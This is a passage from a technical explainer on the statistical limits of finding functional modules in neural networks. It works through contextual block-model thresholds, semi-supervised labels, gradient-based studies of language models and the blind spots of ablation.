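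Researchers can also measure where a graph stands relative to the threshold without knowing its modules. One way is to use the Bethe Hessian, the matrix $(c-1)I + D - \sqrt{c}\,A$, where $A$ holds the links, $D$ the number of links at each node and $c$ the mean of those numbers. In a sparse block model, the number of negative eigenvalues estimates how many groups are detectable. *Detector-Output Instability near the Kesten-Stigum Boundary* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) applied a related margin to a network of political blogs and six other real graphs, and compared the results with those for random graphs that had the same expected degrees. Some of the networks still differed significantly from the random graphs after losing many of their links. For a co-activation graph, the comparison should also include a null model with correlated activations, because the extra triangles that correlation creates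 could otherwise be mistaken for groups.

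## What can weights, gradients and interventions add to activation data?

Weights, gradients and interventions can make a module detectable when activations alone cannot, because each detectability threshold applies to only one kind of data. The Kesten-Stigum threshold applies to an analyst who sees only one graph, and the BBP threshold to one who sees only activity on $T$ inputs. A researcher with full access to a trained network can also read its weights, calculate gradients and switch units off. These all help in theory, but in practice weights can be a poor guide to function, and switching units off can miss a module that has backups.

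### Two weak sources together

*Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues, 2018) analyses a model in which the analyst sees a graph and a list of measurements for each node, called covariates. In one example, the nodes are political blogs, the graph records which blogs link to each other, and the covariates record the words each blog uses. In a neural network, the graph could come from the weights, and the covariates could be each unit's activations on $T$ inputs.

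The graph is a planted partition with two equal groups, mean degree $c$ and a surplus of $\Delta$ links inside the group. Its signal strength is $\lambda = \Delta/\sqrt{c}$, so the graph is enough by itself when $\lambda > 1$. (This $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{c}$ times the one used earlier for the Kesten-Stigum condition.) The covariates of unit $i$ are the $T$ numbers

$$b_i = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{N}}\, v_i\, u + z_i,$$

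where $v_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the unit's group, $u$ is a random pattern common to all $N$ units, and $z_i$ is independent noise with variance 1. The strength $\mu$ is about $N$ times the correlation between two units in the same group. With $\gamma = N/T$, the covariates are enough by themselves when $\mu^2/\gamma > 1$, which is the BBP condition. With both sources, the threshold is

$$\lambda^2 + \frac{\mu^2}{\gamma} = 1.$$

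Suppose each of 10,000 units has, on average, 9.5 links inside its group and 6.5 outside it. The surplus is 3, the threshold for a mean degree of 16 is 4, and $\lambda^2 = 0.56$. Suppose also that units in the same group have a correlation of 0.00015 and that the researcher records 2,500 inputs. Then $\mu = 1.5$, $\gamma = 4$ and $\mu^2/\gamma = 0.56$. Both values are below 1, so neither the links nor the activations show anything about the groups on their own. Together they do, because the sum is 1.125. The researcher would need about 1,900 inputs with the graph and 4,400 without it.

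The two terms add up because of the way cycles combine. In a graph alone, the squared ratio of surplus to scatter for cycles of length $k$ was $\lambda^{2k}/2k$. With covariates, each step of a cycle can follow either a link or a similarity between two units' covariates. By the formulas of Lu and Sen (2020), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Model*, cycles with $l$ covariate steps contribute

$$\frac{1}{2k}\binom{k}{l}\,\lambda^{2(k-l)}\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\gamma}\right)^{l},$$

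and adding this up over $l$ gives $(\lambda^2 + \mu^2/\gamma)^k/2k$. The evidence from long cycles therefore grows without limit only if the sum in brackets exceeds 1. Deshpande and colleagues derived the threshold with methods from physics and proved it for graphs with a large mean degree. Lu and Sen proved it for any mean degree above 1.

The theorem assumes that the noise in the graph is unrelated to the noise in the covariates. A trained network breaks this assumption because its weights produce its activations. Any irregularity in the weights therefore reappears in the true correlations between activations, so adding weight data to activation data should help less than the formula implies.

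### Wiring that only partly matches function

The formula also assumes that the groups in the graph are exactly the groups in the covariates. Gong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Community Detection in Contextual Multi-Layer Stochastic Block Models*, dropped this assumption. Let $(1+r)/2$ be the fraction of units whose group in the wiring is the same as their functional group. If neither source is enough alone, detection requires

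$$\frac{\mu^2}{\gamma} + \frac{r^4 \lambda^2}{1 - (1 - r^4)\lambda^2} > 1.$$

In the example above, a 90% match lowers the left-hand side from 1.125 to 0.91, which makes the groups undetectable again. Detecting them would require a match of at least 94%. Each further graph adds another term of the same form, so a second graph of the same quality, perhaps built from gradients, would raise the total to 1.25 if its mismatches were independent of the first graph's. Gong and colleagues found no information-computation gap for two groups, though they expect gaps with many groups. Their recovery algorithm is too slow for practical use.

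The evidence from small networks on how well wiring matches function is discouraging. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two modules of 100 neurons, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The modules could solve this by each recognising its own digit and passing on a single bit for whether it was odd or even.

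The researchers varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. The modularity of the wiring is then

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the last connections disappear. They measured specialisation in three ways, such as by retraining a module's output layer to name each digit and comparing its accuracy on the two. By two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, which means that fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction were present. By the third it rose earlier, but not by much until about 0.4. A network with $Q = 0.35$, above the rule-of-thumb value for real groups, could have almost no specialisation.

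A later version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), used modules of 25 neurons and added a measure based on disabling a module. Specialisation was again weak even above $Q = 0.4$. It was stronger when neurons or connections were scarce, and weaker when the two digits tended to be the same. It also changed while the network processed a single input, dropping as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate.

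These are toy networks, and the researchers looked for functions only in the two modules they had built. They acknowledge that they could have missed functional groups spread across both. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) similarly concludes that separate modules in an architecture need not acquire meaningful roles. But in that study, making groups of neurons compete for inputs during training produced specialisation with little loss of accuracy.

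So weights are a useful second source of data, free of sampling noise, but a cluster in the weights is weak evidence of a functional module. Weights are most useful where activations provide no information, as with the two networks that had identical hidden activations but different outgoing weights.

### Knowing the groups of a few units

Sometimes a researcher already knows what a few units do and can label them by group. For two groups, Zhang, Moore and Zdeborová (2014), in *Phase transitions in semisupervised clustering of sparse networks*, calculated that knowing any fixed share of the labels above zero removes the sharp threshold for recovery. Sheng and Strohmer (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Clustering of Sparse Graphs*, proved that recovery better than chance is then possible at every signal strength.

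The share of known labels has to stay fixed as the graph grows. Kanade, Mossel and Schramm (2014), in *Global and Local Information in Clustering Labeled Block Models*, proved that a share shrinking to zero does not help below the two-group threshold. The two results are consistent because the benefit grows gradually with the share. In the graph with 9.5 links inside the group and 6.5 outside, no method can do better than chance without labels. Knowing 1% of the labels would let the best method place about 54% of the other nodes correctly, and knowing 10% would raise that to about 63%. (These figures use an approximation for graphs with many links per node.)

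Known labels help more when there are more groups. Where there is an information-computation gap, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy can jump suddenly as the share of known labels rises. With five groups and no links inside groups, these jumps occurred for shares up to about 6%, above which accuracy changed smoothly. Kanade and colleagues proved that, with enough groups, any small fixed share of labels lets a fast algorithm beat chance once nodes average more than one surplus link inside their group. Without labels, the Kesten-Stigum condition requires $\sqrt{c}$ surplus links. Kanade and colleagues' result is encouraging for networks with thousands of modules, though beating chance among that many groups takes very little accuracy.

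Researchers can also use labels to specify which division an algorithm should look for. Zhang and colleagues tested belief propagation on 1,222 political blogs that people had classified as liberal or conservative. When the algorithm was given few of these labels, it often separated blogs with many links from blogs with few, but with enough labels it found the political division. Labels might similarly help a method group a language model's neurons by function rather than by subject matter.

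However, labels help only if the algorithm can use them. *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (2023) reports that revealing 10% of the labels removes the transition for the best possible method in the model with covariates, but a standard spectral algorithm performs as if there were no labels.

Interventions are one way to get labels. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, a researcher could switch off 1% of them (143 neurons) one at a time and note which ability suffers each time. But the theory assumes a random sample, and the easiest neurons to label are those with large individual effects, so neurons with backups would be under-represented.

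Testing two units together gives evidence about whether they belong to the same group. *Statistical Mechanics of Semi-Supervised Clustering in Sparse Graphs* (Ver Steeg, Galstyan and Allahverdyan, 2011) studies such pairwise constraints for two groups. A few constraints lower the detection threshold, and it disappears once there are enough of them to connect a sizeable fraction of the nodes. If the pairs are random, that takes slightly more than one constraint for every two nodes, or about 7,200 for the layer described above. The result assumes that every constraint is correct, which would not be true of constraints from experiments on neurons.

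### Gradients and the organisation of large models

Unlike activations, gradients supply information about each unit's downstream effects, which helped greatly in Goodfire's search of Llama. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every unit.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues used gradients to compare the neurons behind 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks came from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item was a pair of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the gradient of the model's preference for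 the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and affects the answer.

They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two tasks therefore shared roughly 23% of their top neurons if they were in the same domain and 6% if they were not. Random sets of this size would have an overlap of only 0.05%, so the domains are far from fully separate.

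To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task while the model did another task. The replacement values came from the prompt that had the other answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were not.

| Domain of the neurons | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
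|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the same-domain pairs are from formal reasoning, which raises the average. If every domain counted equally, the same-domain drop would be about 19%.

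The size of the drops also depends on the intervention, because values from the other prompt push the model towards a wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, replacing activations with their averages instead cut the same-domain drop from 32.9% to 8.0% for formal reasoning and from 14.9% to 1.8% for physical reasoning. The drops in other domains were still smaller, at 0.6% in both cases. The neurons therefore still matter more for their own domain, but the models can do most of these tasks without the specific information in them.

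Tasks in the same domain often share vocabulary, which could produce neuron overlap without any shared computation. To check this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by prompt similarity. These clusters matched the four domains less closely than clusters based on neuron overlap, which had an ARI of 0.78. The ARI was 0.12 using word counts, 0.36 using word embeddings, 0.39 using sentence embeddings and 0.04 using Qwen2.5-32B's own input embeddings. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each kind of similarity. The effect was smallest after controlling for sentence embeddings, so similar meaning may explain part of the overlap.

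As another control, they ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. The analysis separated language from the other tasks but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. If the prompts alone had caused the pattern, it should have appeared in GPT-2 too, unless GPT-2 was too small to represent the differences between the prompts.

People had sorted the tasks into domains in advance, partly by judgment, because many of the tasks have never been tested in brain scans. The clustering that reached 0.78 grouped tasks rather than neurons, and the researchers set the number of clusters to four. The results are good evidence that large models use partly separate neurons for different kinds of task, but they do not show that a search without known tasks would find those neurons, or that each domain is a single module.

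### What switching units off can miss

Ablation, which means disabling units and observing the output, is the most direct test of whether a candidate group matters. But disabling one unit at a time can miss redundant units, such as those in Tomaszewski's pairs, because the other unit can still produce the output. Gradients can miss them too. If the output is $y = \min(a + b, 1)$ and both units are at 1, a small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero.

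Testing neurons in groups solves this problem, but there are too many larger groups to test them all. A layer of 14,336 neurons has 103 million pairs. At an assumed rate of 1,000 tests per second, testing every pair would take a little over a day, every set of three about 16 years, and every set of six about 380 billion years. A module with six interchangeable neurons spread across several layers would be even harder to find this way.

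One approach that takes less computation is to disable every neuron in a layer except one and check whether the ability survives. This takes one test per neuron and finds neurons that are each sufficient alone, which ordinary ablation misses. Both methods fail when an ability needs any two of three neurons, because it survives the removal of any one but needs more than one to work. Disabling thousands of neurons at once also puts the network in a state it never normally reaches, so losing the ability may be weak evidence about the neuron that was kept.

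Grammar and physical reasoning may not have separate modules even if disabling one set of neurons harms grammar but not physical reasoning, and disabling another does the reverse. Béna and Goodman cite work in neuroscience showing that such results can wrongly suggest separate modules when they rest on single lesions. Han and colleagues ran experiments of this form, although they disabled over a thousand neurons at a time and compared many pairs of tasks.

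Clustering makes group ablation practical by proposing which groups to test. A few thousand candidate groups need only a few thousand tests, and a researcher can then try every subset of a small group, since 20 neurons have about a million subsets. But clustering may put a neuron and its backup in different groups. If the backup is active only when the first neuron fails, the two will rarely be active together in ordinary recordings, and disabling either group will appear to have no effect. Recording activity again while the first neuron's group is disabled could reveal the backup, because its activation should then rise.
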